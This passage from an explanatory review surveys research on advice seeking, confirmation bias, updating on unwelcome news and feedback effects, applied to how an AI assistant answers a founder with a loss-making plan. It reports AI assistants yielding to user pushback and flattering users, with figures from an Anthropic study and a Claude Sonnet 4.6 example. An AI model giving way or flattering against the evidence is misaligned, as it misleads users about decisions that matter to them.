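None of these experiments shows that people consult others in order to feel confident. Confidence may be a welcome side effect, and it helps a founder who has a sound plan but has been putting off acting on it. It is a concern for an assistant trained on momentary approval, because a user may rate a conversation highly for leaving them feeling sure, whether or not it improved the decision.

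### The costs and benefits of asking at work

The longest line of research on asking comes from workplaces. It studies feedback seeking, which means deliberately looking for information about how well one is doing or whether one is right. In 1983, Ashford and Cummings argued that employees actively seek feedback instead of waiting for their manager to comment. Later researchers built on their work and proposed that employees ask if they expect the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, a new employee who asks "was that report any good?" might learn how to do the job better, but might also look incompetent.

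Asking takes effort and can make a person look bad to others, and the answer can hurt their opinion of themselves. Ashford and Cummings also distinguished asking directly, which researchers call inquiry, from monitoring, which means drawing conclusions from how others behave. For example, an employee can learn something without asking by noticing that the manager forwards a colleague's reports to the board but never theirs.

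*How are we doing after 30 years?* (Anseel, Beatty and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 69 articles on feedback seeking in real or closely simulated workplaces. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Employees who saw more drawbacks to asking asked less (−0.25), but they watched for cues about their performance about as much as anyone else (−0.01). The account predicts this pattern if the main drawback is being seen to ask. Employees who valued feedback more sought more of it (0.44).

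Younger employees and those newer to their job or organisation sought more feedback. So did people who were confident they could do their work (0.21) and people with supportive, intellectually stimulating leaders (0.33). General self-esteem made almost no difference (0.04), although the paper's abstract lists it as a positive influence. Employees who had received a lot of positive or negative feedback also sought more.

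Employees who felt more uncertain sought slightly less feedback (−0.12, from only three studies), and those with unclear job roles sought neither more nor less. This contradicts a central assumption of the field, that people seek feedback to reduce uncertainty. Uncertain employees may have the most to learn from asking but also be the most afraid of looking incompetent.

Feedback seeking also had little connection with job performance. The overall correlation was 0.07, so differences in feedback seeking account for about 0.5% of the variance in performance. The correlation for direct asking was 0.13, based on four studies. Feedback seeking was more strongly correlated with job satisfaction (0.27) and with building relationships at work (0.53).

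A weak correlation could hide a real benefit from feedback if employees ask for more of it when they are struggling. Employees may also ask for feedback and then discount it, as judges do with advice. But the result does undermine the assumption that someone who asks for criticism will improve. Anseel and colleagues also excluded studies of advice seeking, so their evidence applies more directly to questions like "How am I doing?" than "What should I do?"

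Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Flexibility and Advice Network Centrality*, asked insurance salespeople in China which colleagues they went to for help with work problems. The salespeople more often named colleagues who scored high on adapting their thinking to a situation, but only if those colleagues did not change their behaviour much to suit their audience. Hu and colleagues suggest that flexible colleagues solve problems well, offer validation and make asking less embarrassing. The survey recorded who asked whom but did not measure embarrassment, so this explanation remains untested.

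### How often people ask chatbots for guidance

Companies that run chatbots can count requests on a much larger scale. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Deming, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that they had a language model label nearly 1 million messages, including whether each one asked for personal advice. The researchers did not ask users what they wanted.

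United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that practical guidance accounted for about 29% of ChatGPT use. That category covers workout plans, hobby ideas and tutoring, so much of it has little to do with difficult personal decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, though at 2.5 billion messages a day that is still about 48 million.

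OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that practical guidance was still among ChatGPT's leading uses. OpenAI also sorts messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing", and asking was the largest group outside work. But an earlier OpenAI report (2026) defines asking as seeking information or advice, so the category would include both a question about the capital of Peru and a question about leaving a marriage.

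Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. They then used a model to find conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

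| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance on ChatGPT, including tutoring and ideas | about 29% of messages | United Nations University |
| Relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT | 1.9% of messages | ITPro |
| Personal guidance on Claude | about 6% of conversations | Anthropic |
| Relationship guidance on Claude | about 0.7% of conversations | calculated from Anthropic's figures |

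These figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, so none of them is the definitive rate at which people ask AI for advice. Public discussion can also give a different impression from these figures. A widely read Harvard Business Review ranking put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI, but Deming notes in a newsletter post about the ChatGPT study that the ranking drew on online forums such as Reddit and Quora. People probably post about their most striking conversations and rarely about routine requests such as meal plans.

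### Which costs a machine removes

The workplace research suggests that some deterrents to asking for advice might be weaker when the advisor is a machine. Asking takes less effort because the assistant is available at any hour and doesn't tire of follow-up questions. Users also have less reason to worry about looking incompetent, since the assistant is not a colleague who could hold the question against them when promotions are decided. According to Du and colleagues, earlier research found that male leaders who sought help were rated less competent than those who did not. Users can also ignore an assistant's suggestion without offending anyone.

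If so, asking an assistant would resemble monitoring, which employees did about equally often whatever drawbacks they saw in seeking feedback. The people who gain most would be those who now stay silent, such as uncertain employees who are afraid to ask a manager. This prediction is plausible, but none of these studies compared asking a machine with asking a person. A proper test would give people the same embarrassing question, randomly assign them to a machine or a person, and record who asks and how much they disclose.

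Some drawbacks would remain. Learning that a plan loses money can hurt a founder's self-esteem even if nobody else is watching. The conversations are also not fully private. ITPro reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users that they have no legal confidentiality.

Some benefits of asking a person may also be lost when people ask an assistant instead. Employees who seek feedback tend to build relationships at work, and asking a colleague may be one way they do so. A colleague who approved a decision can also share the blame for it, but a manager is unlikely to accept a chatbot's approval as a defense. Many people, though, may have no other advisor. Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional.

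### Inferring the motive from the question

An assistant has to guess a user's motive from the text, and the same words can come from different motives. A user who describes an argument with their sister and asks, "am I wrong?" might want a verdict, perhaps because they are deciding whether to apologise. They might already feel guilty and want comfort, or they might want support for the next round of the argument.

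Context helps show what a person wants, but less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask this question, of whom 60 want a verdict and 40 want comfort. If 24 of the comfort seekers and 18 of those who want a verdict add "I feel awful about it", the phrase is twice as common among comfort seekers (60% versus 30%). Yet only 24 of the 42 people who add it, or 57%, want comfort, so an assistant that treated the phrase as a request for comfort would misread the other 43%.

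Users' replies to advice also give some evidence of why they asked. In Anthropic's study, people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Some may have wanted agreement from the start, while others may have been correcting an assistant that had only part of the story. Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, so it sometimes gave way when it should have held its position.

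An assistant can sometimes serve both motives. When one user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer after the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This answered the question and also responded to the worry behind it.

If an assistant offers only comfort to a user who wanted a verdict, the user may never find out that it left something out. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because the user can say they wanted comfort and the assistant can change its tone. When the motive is unclear, this is a reason to include the verdict and to use the guess about motive mainly to decide how to begin.

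Self-reports about why people seek advice have problems too. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, gave 3,517 adults in 12 countries everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a neighbour at the expense of one's own harvest. In every society, people most often said they would rely on their own intuition or reasoning, and they considered this the wisest course. Yet they expected others in their culture to rely on friends' advice about as often as on their own judgement. They may have overstated their own independence or misjudged others. In much of the survey, choosing friends' advice also meant following it against one's own reasoning, so people who rejected that option might still have been glad to hear what their friends thought.

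Usage records avoid this problem, since they capture what people typed when they had a real question. But they don't show what users left out, whom else they might have asked or what they did afterwards. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, but some of the other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. Models also labelled the data, and Claude's users are not representative of the public. Anthropic proposes to interview people some time after they receive guidance. This could show whether they acted on the advice and what they now think of it, though their answers would still be self-reported.

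## Experiments on when people want to hear that they are wrong

When a question doesn't show whether the user wants criticism, an assistant could consider how experienced the user is, how attached they are to their plan, and whether they can still change it. Psychologists have studied such features by letting people choose between praise and criticism, or between articles that support their view and articles that challenge it. In some of these experiments most people chose disconfirmation, which is any information that counts against what a person believes, plans or thinks of themselves. In others most people avoided it.

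### Experience and the choice of feedback

Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012), in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, predicted that people would want more criticism as they gained expertise. In their first study, 87 students in French classes rated their interest in two kinds of instructor on a seven-point scale. One focused on what students did well, and the other on their mistakes and how to fix them. Advanced students preferred the instructor who corrected mistakes (5.45 to 4.25). Beginners rated the two almost equally (4.92 and 4.96).

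In the second study, 81 students listed what they did for the environment, then had to choose whether a consultant would tell them which of their actions were effective or which were ineffective. Among students who regularly attended environmental groups, 92% asked about the ineffective actions, compared with 74% of those who belonged to no such group.

Environmentalists may differ from other students in more than experience, so the third study manipulated how experienced people felt. Seventy-three women reported how often they had manicures or painted their nails. For some, the highest option on the scale was "more than once every 2 years", which made almost anyone look like a frequent user. For others, it was "once a week". The two groups had similar habits, but everyone in the group that felt experienced chose advice on improving over praise, compared with 74% of the other group.

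In the fourth study, 26 students who knew no German copied out German passages and chose their feedback after each of six rounds. The share who asked how they could improve rose unevenly from half after the first round to 82% after the last. The fifth study measured reactions instead of choices. Fifty-two people read an article that either praised or attacked their city's recycling programme. Those who had just answered easy questions about the environment, and so felt knowledgeable, rated the attack higher than those who felt less knowledgeable did (5.56 against 4.68 out of seven) and the praise lower (3.80 against 5.50).

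Experts seek criticism more often than novices do, but the usual summary that novices seek praise and experts seek criticism is true only in this relative sense. In both the environmental and the nail-care studies, about three quarters of the novices chose criticism. The French beginners and the students who had just typed German for 30 seconds split evenly. Most of the studies paired criticism with advice on how to improve, so some people may have put up with the criticism to get the advice.

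Finkelstein and Fishbach explain the shift by what people are trying to learn from feedback. A beginner is still working out whether a goal is worthwhile and achievable. Praise suggests that it is, which strengthens their commitment. Someone with experience has usually settled that question and wants to know whether they are making enough progress, and criticism shows them where to work harder.

The researchers tested this explanation on 232 people, who typed German passages and received praise or criticism either after the first round (the novices) or just before the last of 15 (the "experts"). After praise, the novices said they cared more about their typing than the experts did (4.67 against 3.68). After criticism, the experts felt more strongly that their progress was insufficient (4.93 against 3.96). Both results fit the explanation. But participants did not choose their feedback, so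 the experiment could not show that concern with progress makes experts ask for criticism. The "experts" had also typed for only about seven minutes, and people typed fewer words in the last round than in the second, so some of the experts may have been tired.

### Reading that supports or challenges a view

People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe or have decided. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract, and then pick articles from a list in which half the titles support the decision and half oppose it.

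On average, people preferred the agreeable material by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure called d. Hart and colleagues convert this into odds using odds = exp(1.81 × d), which gives about 1.92 to 1. If each person picked one of two articles, about 66 in 100 would pick the agreeable one. The table applies the same conversion to the conditions that changed the preference. Many of the studies used ratings instead of a single choice, so the percentages are only illustrative.

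| Condition | Groups of participants | d | Would pick the agreeable article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 300 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue tied to the person's values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to their values | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Person unsure of their view | 40 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Person confident in their view | 36 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Articles from poor sources | 23 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeable article more useful for the task | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
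| Challenging article more useful for the task | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

The preference for agreeable material reversed only when challenging material was useful, and that reversal rests on 11 groups. In some of those studies, people were preparing for a debate, so they were reading the other side's arguments to rebut them, not to find out whether those arguments were right. Having a decision to make was not enough to make people seek out objections. Across all the groups with a task for which challenging material was useful, including those 11, people still preferred agreeable material by 0.31, compared with 0.39 when they had no task.

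Commitment strengthened people's preference for agreeable material. In studies that compared levels of commitment, the preference was 0.43 for highly committed people, 0.24 for moderately committed people and 0.15 for those with little commitment. Finkelstein and Fishbach expect committed people to want criticism, but they use the word differently. They mean valuing a goal, such as running a profitable business, while Hart and colleagues mean attachment to a position, which grows when someone has defended it to others or freely put a lot of work into it. A founder can be committed in both senses, and may welcome advice on making the business succeed but avoid any suggestion that it can't.

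Fear may also draw people to reassuring information. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022), people facing a suggested threat to their health tended to choose such information, possibly even when it conflicted with their own opinion. The researchers call this conclusion tentative.

Half of the groups in the meta-analysis come from work published by 1981, and 84% of the groups consisted of university students. Participants could see from the titles which articles would disagree with them, whereas a user who asks an assistant "what do you think?" doesn't know what the answer will be.

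### People who already think badly of themselves

Some people would rather hear criticism than praise. The psychologist William Swann argues that people look for feedback that confirms how they see themselves, even when that view is unfavourable, because it makes their social world more predictable. He calls this self-verification. In a 1992 experiment by Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler, people with negative views of themselves tended to choose to meet someone who had judged them unfavourably rather than someone who had judged them favourably.

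Critics argue that the wish for flattering information is usually stronger than the wish for self-verification. When Sedikides (1993) had people choose questions to ask themselves about their traits, self-enhancement shaped their choices more than self-verification did. In a 2010 review, Kwang and Swann suggest that both motives are real but affect different responses. Praise tends to make people feel better whatever they think of themselves, but people with low self-regard are more likely to consider criticism accurate. Self-verification also can't easily explain why experts want criticism. Finkelstein and Fishbach point out that experts who wanted to confirm their view of themselves should ask for praise of their ability.

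A user who writes "this is probably hopeless, tear it apart" may therefore be asking the assistant to agree that the plan is hopeless. If the plan is sound, saying so contradicts the user's view, and inventing faults to satisfy the request would be sycophantic.

### What people expect of honesty and what they experience

Few people volunteer criticism, even when it would obviously help. Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *Just Letting You Know . . .*, sent researchers around a university campus with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed, four had told the researcher.

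Abi-Esber and colleagues then compared how much people want to hear about a mistake with how much others think they do. In the first experiment, 721 people imagined ten situations at work, such as mispronouncing a client's name or making an error in a report. Those who imagined making the mistake rated their wish to be told at 7.66 out of ten, while those who imagined noticing it guessed 6.16. The gap was similar when 398 people recalled real incidents (7.28 against 5.43), and it was no smaller when people imagined a close friend instead of a stranger. Observers seem to guess too low mainly because they underestimate how useful the information would be. Their errors about how uncomfortable it would feel mattered less and were inconsistent across the experiments.

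Imagining themselves in the other person's place helped observers judge how much that person wanted criticism, but they still guessed too low. In an experiment with 561 people, observers guessed 4.21 without special instructions and 5.75 after this exercise, while the people who had made the mistakes reported 7.80. The exercise therefore reduced the error by about 43%. Crowdworkers do something similar when they compare answers while imagining that they wrote the request. They might also underestimate how much the real user wants criticism, although this experiment did not test that.

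Speakers seem to misjudge honesty more generally. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) asked some participants to be completely honest with everyone they met for three days, and others to be kind or to pay attention to how they communicated. In two laboratory experiments, described in UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, people answered difficult personal questions honestly or gave negative feedback to someone close to them. In all three experiments, honesty was more pleasant and more socially connecting than people expected. *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate* (Le and colleagues, 2025) also found benefits from honesty.

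Part of that benefit may not carry over to an assistant. The listener may feel closer to a friend for taking the risk of raising something awkward, but an assistant takes no such risk. The value of its criticism therefore has to come from the content.

### Wanting criticism and welcoming it

Two of the experiments by Abi-Esber and colleagues measured reactions before and after real feedback. This design addresses the objection that people may claim in a survey to want to know about their mistakes because it sounds mature, and then resent the criticism when it arrives.

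In one experiment, 50 pairs of friends, roommates or romantic partners met on a video call, and one member of each pair gave the other feedback on a subject such as phone use, laundry or reckless driving. Beforehand, 86% of the receivers said they would choose to hear the feedback, but only 48% of the givers said they would choose to give it. The receivers' ratings of how much they valued the feedback did not change significantly afterwards. The paper's text describes a slight rise in these ratings, but its averages fall from 7.09 to 6.61.

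In the other experiment, 102 pairs took part in a public-speaking contest with a $50 prize. One person in each pair gave a practice speech, heard the other's comments and then gave a final speech. Speakers' average desire for feedback rose from 7.25 to 7.68 out of ten as it drew closer. Afterwards, they valued the feedback slightly more than they had expected to (7.55 against 7.24) and reported much less discomfort than they had predicted. Speakers who received more constructive comments improved more, though the correlation was weak (0.23) and does not show that the comments caused the improvement.

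These results weaken the objection for small, correctable faults, but they don't settle it for a flaw that could make a project fail. The speakers had spent ten minutes writing their speeches, and they heard an average of 5.5 positive comments and 3.9 negative ones. It is easier for a person to hear that a hand gesture was distracting than that their business can't make money.

There is also evidence that people can ask for criticism and then respond badly to it. Two weeks after the students in the environmental study had chosen their feedback, Finkelstein and Fishbach randomly gave them praise or criticism and asked how much of a possible $25 prize they would donate to Greenpeace. Students outside the environmental groups pledged an average of $8.31 after praise but only $1.24 after criticism, although most of them had asked for criticism. The pattern was similar whether or not students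 received the kind of feedback they had chosen. Students who regularly attended the groups pledged more after criticism ($8.53) than after praise ($2.92).

### When people accept a comforting lie

Most people accept some lies told out of kindness. Levine (2022), in *Community Standards of Deception*, found that people consider a lie ethical, and would want to be lied to themselves, when it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm is unnecessary when the truth would hurt now and the person could do little with it. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, give the examples of telling someone that you dislike their gift or their cooking. The same truth can become more useful without hurting any less. A guest can reasonably praise a dull stew at a dinner party, but not if the cook plans to open a restaurant with it next month.

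These judgments don't justify lying by an assistant. They compare honesty with deception, but an assistant can often avoid needless harm by leaving a point out or waiting until the user asks. They also concern single acts, and people who excuse a well-meant lie in one case still tend to endorse honesty as a general policy. An assistant's behaviour is closer to a policy because it answers so many people in similar situations. If users learned that it praised hopeless plans to spare people's feelings, they would have less reason to believe its praise of good ones.

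### Grading the conditions

The best-supported sign that someone wants to hear they are wrong is that they can fix the error. People wanted to hear about fixable mistakes in every experiment by Abi-Esber and colleagues, and most people chose advice on improving in Finkelstein and Fishbach's experiments. Abi-Esber and colleagues didn't study mistakes that people can't fix, so the evidence that people want to hear less about those comes from Levine's work on acceptable lies.

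Criticism is more useful when people can still change their decision, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are then more likely to want it. Levine's findings imply that people think others should tell them the truth while they can still use it. Yet Hart and colleagues found almost the same preference for agreeable information whether people could reverse their decision (0.37) or not (0.36). A second statistical method gave a stronger preference when the decision was reversible (0.47 against 0.32), perhaps because people who can still change their minds have more doubts to quiet.

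High stakes are a good reason for an assistant to point out a mistake, but a poor sign that the user wants to hear about it. In the imagined work situations, people wanted to hear about the more consequential mistakes slightly less than the minor ones (7.55 against 7.78). The serious mistakes also seemed harder to fix and more the person's own fault, which may have hidden an effect of stakes alone. Observers expected a much larger drop in how much the person wanted to know, from 6.97 for minor mistakes to 5.34 for consequential ones. Hart and colleagues likewise found no reliable drop in selectivity when the outcome mattered to the person.

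There is moderate evidence that skill is a sign that someone wants criticism, but knowing a person's skill helps little in practice, because most novices also chose criticism when they had to pick. Only indirect evidence supports the idea that commitment to a goal makes people want criticism, while the evidence that attachment to a position makes them avoid it is considerably stronger.

### The business plan before and after the money is spent

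Before borrowing the $40,000, the founder could still run a longer pilot, spend less to win each customer or raise the price. People most consistently say they want to hear about an error when the decision is still open and they can fix it, so the assistant should mention the loss of $30 per customer even though the founder only asked what it thought. A first-time founder should hear about it too. The donation experiment suggests that criticism alone might discourage them, which is a reason to add, truthfully, that the market research is sound.

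Suppose the founder has already spent the $40,000 on advertising, which bought about 444 customers at $90 each. If they stay four months, as in the pilot, they will bring in about $26,700, and the founder will lose roughly $13,300. The founder now asks for help with a pitch for a second loan of the same size. The information is as useful as before because the founder can still avoid a second loss. They may want it less, though, because they have defended the plan to a lender and worked on it for months, and people in that position tend to prefer information that agrees with them. An assistant that criticized the plan only when the user seemed to want criticism would probably keep quiet just before the founder lost another $13,300.

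If the business has already closed when the founder asks, "was it a stupid idea?", discussing the retention figures can't save it. Many people would accept some comfort here, and the assistant can truthfully say that the research was careful and the plan was clearly written. Whether to go through the forecast now depends on whether the founder means to start another business, which the assistant can ask.

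## Experiments on how people respond to unwelcome feedback

Criticism helps a founder only if they take it in. The judge-advisor experiments show that people discount other people's estimates, but they use questions that few people care much about getting wrong, such as the date of the Dead Sea Scrolls. Economists have run similar experiments with news that people do care about, such as how their intelligence or looks compare with others'. They compare people's reactions with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

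### News about one's own intelligence

Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave students a four-minute IQ test online and asked each for the probability that they had scored in the top half. To reward honest answers, the researchers asked what chance of winning $3 in a lottery would be as attractive to them as winning $3 if they had scored in the top half. Students then received four reports and restated the probability after each. Each report placed them in the top or bottom half, and they knew it was correct 75% of the time.

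Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that they are in the top half, and reports are correct 75% of the time. Among 100 such students, 60 belong in the top half and 40 in the bottom. A "bottom half" report goes wrongly to 15 of the 60 and rightly to 30 of the 40. Only 15 of the 45 students who see that report are in the top half, so the student's belief should fall to 33%. By the same reasoning, a "top half" report should raise it to 82% (45 out of 55).

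The calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, and each report should multiply or divide the odds by 3, because a report is three times as likely to be right as wrong. Mobius and colleagues let people respond more weakly than this:

odds after a "top half" report = odds before × 3^a

odds after a "bottom half" report = odds before ÷ 3^b

Both a and b equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who ignores the reports. The estimates were 0.37 for a and 0.30 for b. (The full model also allows people to underweight their earlier belief, but they gave it close to full weight.) With these estimates, the student at 60% rises to 69% after good news and falls to 52% after bad news, compared with 82% and 33% under Bayes' rule.

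On average, students revised their beliefs 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, and good news moved them 15% further than bad news did. Two good reports and two bad ones should cancel out, but with the estimated weights they would raise the student's confidence from 60% to about 64%. Students who actually received two of each did end up significantly more confident than they began. The main analysis covers 656 people and excludes the 38% of the sample who had ever moved in the wrong direction or had never moved at all. The main conclusions also held with everyone included.

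Poor arithmetic could explain some of this. The researchers give two reasons to suspect pride played a part. Students who did well on the IQ test were just as biased as those who did badly. And when some students returned a month later to judge a robot's performance from the same kind of reports, they followed Bayes' rule much more closely. Only 39 people remained in that comparison after exclusions. *Managing Self-Confidence*, the version published in 2022, also reports that both biases were much weaker when students' egos were not involved.

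Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found a similar pattern when people received news about their own intelligence or beauty. People responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they paid too little attention to how strong bad news was, and their responses to it were harder to predict. The direction of the news made no difference in a neutral task.

### Whether good news counts for more

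Other researchers have not found this asymmetry, or have found the reverse. In *Good news and bad news are still news*, Coutts (2018) asked 326 people to judge the probability of four events. The events were scoring in the top 15% on a maths and English quiz, correctly guessing the temperature on a past day, and two outcomes that depended on dice. For each event, each person had a 50% chance of being given a stake that could pay $80 if the event happened. They then received three reports about the event, each correct two thirds of the time.

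| Experiment | Weight on favourable or "yes" reports | Weight on unfavourable or "no" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mobius and colleagues, own IQ score | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Coutts, own quiz score or an $80 stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Coutts, no personal or financial stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |

A weight of 1 would match Bayes' rule. Coutts's participants gave more weight to bad news than to good news, even when the event was a dice outcome that meant nothing to them, so a desire to feel good can't explain the pattern. The events were unlikely and 63% of the reports were negative. People who saw more negative reports also favoured them more strongly, so the asymmetry may come partly from a tendency to trust reports that fit the earlier evidence.

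The choice of comparison also affects how the results are explained. In Coutts's experiment, updating was more lopsided when people judged their own quiz score than when they judged someone else's, but it was similarly lopsided when they judged dice. Without the dice task, pride would have been a natural explanation. Mobius and colleagues had only the robot task as a control, so their explanation is open to the same doubt. Coutts also describes an experiment by Barron in which £10 depended on which of two urns a set of balls came from, and people gave no extra weight to good news. In another, by Ertac, people gave more weight to bad news about ability.

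Psychologists have separately debated whether people respond more to good news than to bad news about their own risks. In a study by Sharot and colleagues (2011), people estimated their chance of misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, learned the average rate, and estimated again. They revised their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic.

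A person's own risk can reasonably differ from the average, and that alone can make them respond more to good news than to bad. Suppose someone lives in a guarded building and has good reason to think their odds of burglary are half the average. If they believe the average risk is 40%, they will put their own at 25%. On learning that the average is really 30%, they should lower their estimate to 17.6%, a fall of 7.4 points. If they had believed the average was 20%, they would have started at 11.1%, and the same news should have raised their estimate by 6.5 points. In both cases they were wrong about the average by ten points and followed Bayes' rule, but their estimate moved further when the news was good. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the optimistic pattern persists after correcting for this effect, and the dispute remains unresolved.

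There is better evidence that people often don't respond to feedback at all than that they accept good news and dismiss bad news. Training an assistant on the second assumption would therefore be unsafe. In the experiment by Mobius and colleagues, about 36% of participants repeated their previous answer after each report. In Coutts's experiment, 41% of the answers after a report were the same as before. A founder who reads about the loss of $30 per customer and changes nothing may be protecting their pride, but people also leave their answers unchanged when the subject is dice, where pride is not at stake.

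### When feedback makes performance worse

Employers and teachers usually want feedback to improve people's work, and researchers have been testing whether it does for about a century. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received information about their performance and people who did not. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put the average person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, reports that the comparisons came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants.

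In more than a third of the comparisons, though, feedback lowered performance. If the effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.41, their standard deviation must be about 0.95, more than twice the average, for a third of them to fall below zero. Chance variation between small studies explains some of that spread, but Kluger and DeNisi conclude that it can't explain the harmful cases.

In a later review of their meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi report no difference, on average, between the effects of information about failure and information about success, so the evidence does not support blaming criticism when feedback does harm. Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, cites the same meta-analysis for the claim that positive feedback reliably improves performance while negative feedback often helps less or does harm, but Kluger and DeNisi's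 own summary contradicts that claim.

To explain this, Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback helps less as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self. A person at work can attend to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to what the result means about them. An employee who hears that a spreadsheet column adds up wrongly will look at that column, while one who hears that they are careless may spend the afternoon thinking about whether their manager dislikes them.

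The same account predicts that praise makes feedback less effective, because praise also turns attention to the self. Kluger and DeNisi tested this by comparing kinds of feedback across studies, and found that feedback worked better when it included the correct solution and worse when it contained praise or threatened people's self-esteem. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average, because studies that used praise may have differed in other ways, but they still count against the common advice to wrap criticism in compliments. An assistant that opens with "you're clearly a talented founder" may please the user but make the correction less useful.

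### Learning from one's own mistakes

If failure turns attention to the self, people might learn less from finding out they were wrong than from finding out they were right. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach reported this difference in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which describes five studies with 1,674 participants.

In one version, participants saw two symbols from an ancient script and guessed which stood for an animal. They then learned whether they were right. Because there were only two options, either result showed them which symbol was the animal. When later asked which of the same symbols stood for a non-living object, participants who had guessed correctly did better. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Fishbach works, the difference disappeared when people learned from someone else's answers instead of their own. The researchers concluded that failure threatens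 the ego and that people stop paying attention.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* describes a flaw in the test. Suppose a participant guesses that symbol A is the animal and learns nothing from the feedback. When later asked to pick the non-living object, they will probably choose B to stay consistent with their first guess. B is correct only if that guess was right, so people who learned nothing score well after success and badly after failure.

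In a hypothetical example, 100 people succeed and 100 fail, and 40 in each group learn from the feedback. Of the other 60 in each group, 42 answer consistently with their first guess and 18 don't. The success group gets 82 answers right (40 + 42) and the failure group gets 58 (40 + 18), a gap of 24 points even though both groups learned the same amount. In an experiment reported in the commentary, participants received no feedback, and sorting them into "success" and "failure" groups afterwards reproduced the effect.

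The result with other people's answers doesn't favor the original conclusion over consistent guessing, because both explanations predict that the gap will vanish. Someone who never made a guess has no guess to be consistent with. People may still learn less from failure, but this task can't show it unless researchers can rule out consistent guessing.

Fishbach maintains in the 2026 review that people learn less from failure than from success, but describes two barriers instead of one. Failure hurts, and it is also harder to reason about, since a person has to drop an idea and work out what should replace it. A game with three boxes separates the second barrier from the first. The boxes hold a win of 80 cents, a win of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can find out where the small win is or where the loss is. Knowing where the loss is lets a player avoid it and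 pick one of the other two, for an average of 50 cents. Knowing where the small win is lets a player take the 20 cents or gamble on the other two, which average 30. About a third of players still preferred to locate the small win. Hurt feelings can't explain this preference, because the players hadn't yet failed at anything.

Comparing failure with success can also make criticism look less useful than it is. Fishbach reports that people who try a question, get it wrong and then see the answer learn more than people who see the question and answer together. When a founder's forecast is already wrong, an assistant has to decide whether to point out the error. It rarely has a success to report instead.

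### Doubting the test, avoiding the answer and leaving the critic

People who receive bad news can also doubt its source. In a 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez, participants dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme condition. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they were at risk. Those who thought they were at risk spent longer checking the strip and rated the test as less accurate. Checking a worrying result is sensible, since a mistake could have serious consequences, but the participants who thought they were healthy had just as much reason to want an accurate test and accepted the result more quickly.

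Others would rather not know how they did. After students took an IQ test, Mobius and colleagues let them bid for a fully reliable report of whether they had scored in the top half. About 10% were willing to pay to avoid it, and less confident students were more likely to do so. Some students happened to get a harder version of the test, which made them less confident, and the researchers used this difference to show that low confidence itself increased avoidance. This suggests that some of an assistant's most anxious users will not ask the question that matters most to them.

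A third response is to move away from the critic. A 2017 working paper by Green, Gino and Staats reported that employees moved away from colleagues who reviewed them less favourably than they reviewed themselves. Between 2021 and 2023, journals retracted four other papers co-written by Gino because of problems with the data, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data. The working paper's claim needs an independent replication before anyone builds on it. The idea is plausible enough to worry a company that sells an assistant, because a user can leave a chatbot far more easily than an employee can leave a colleague. Users who leave also stop giving ratings, so the remaining ratings would come from people who mind criticism less or have received less of it.

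### Changing the delivery and keeping the message

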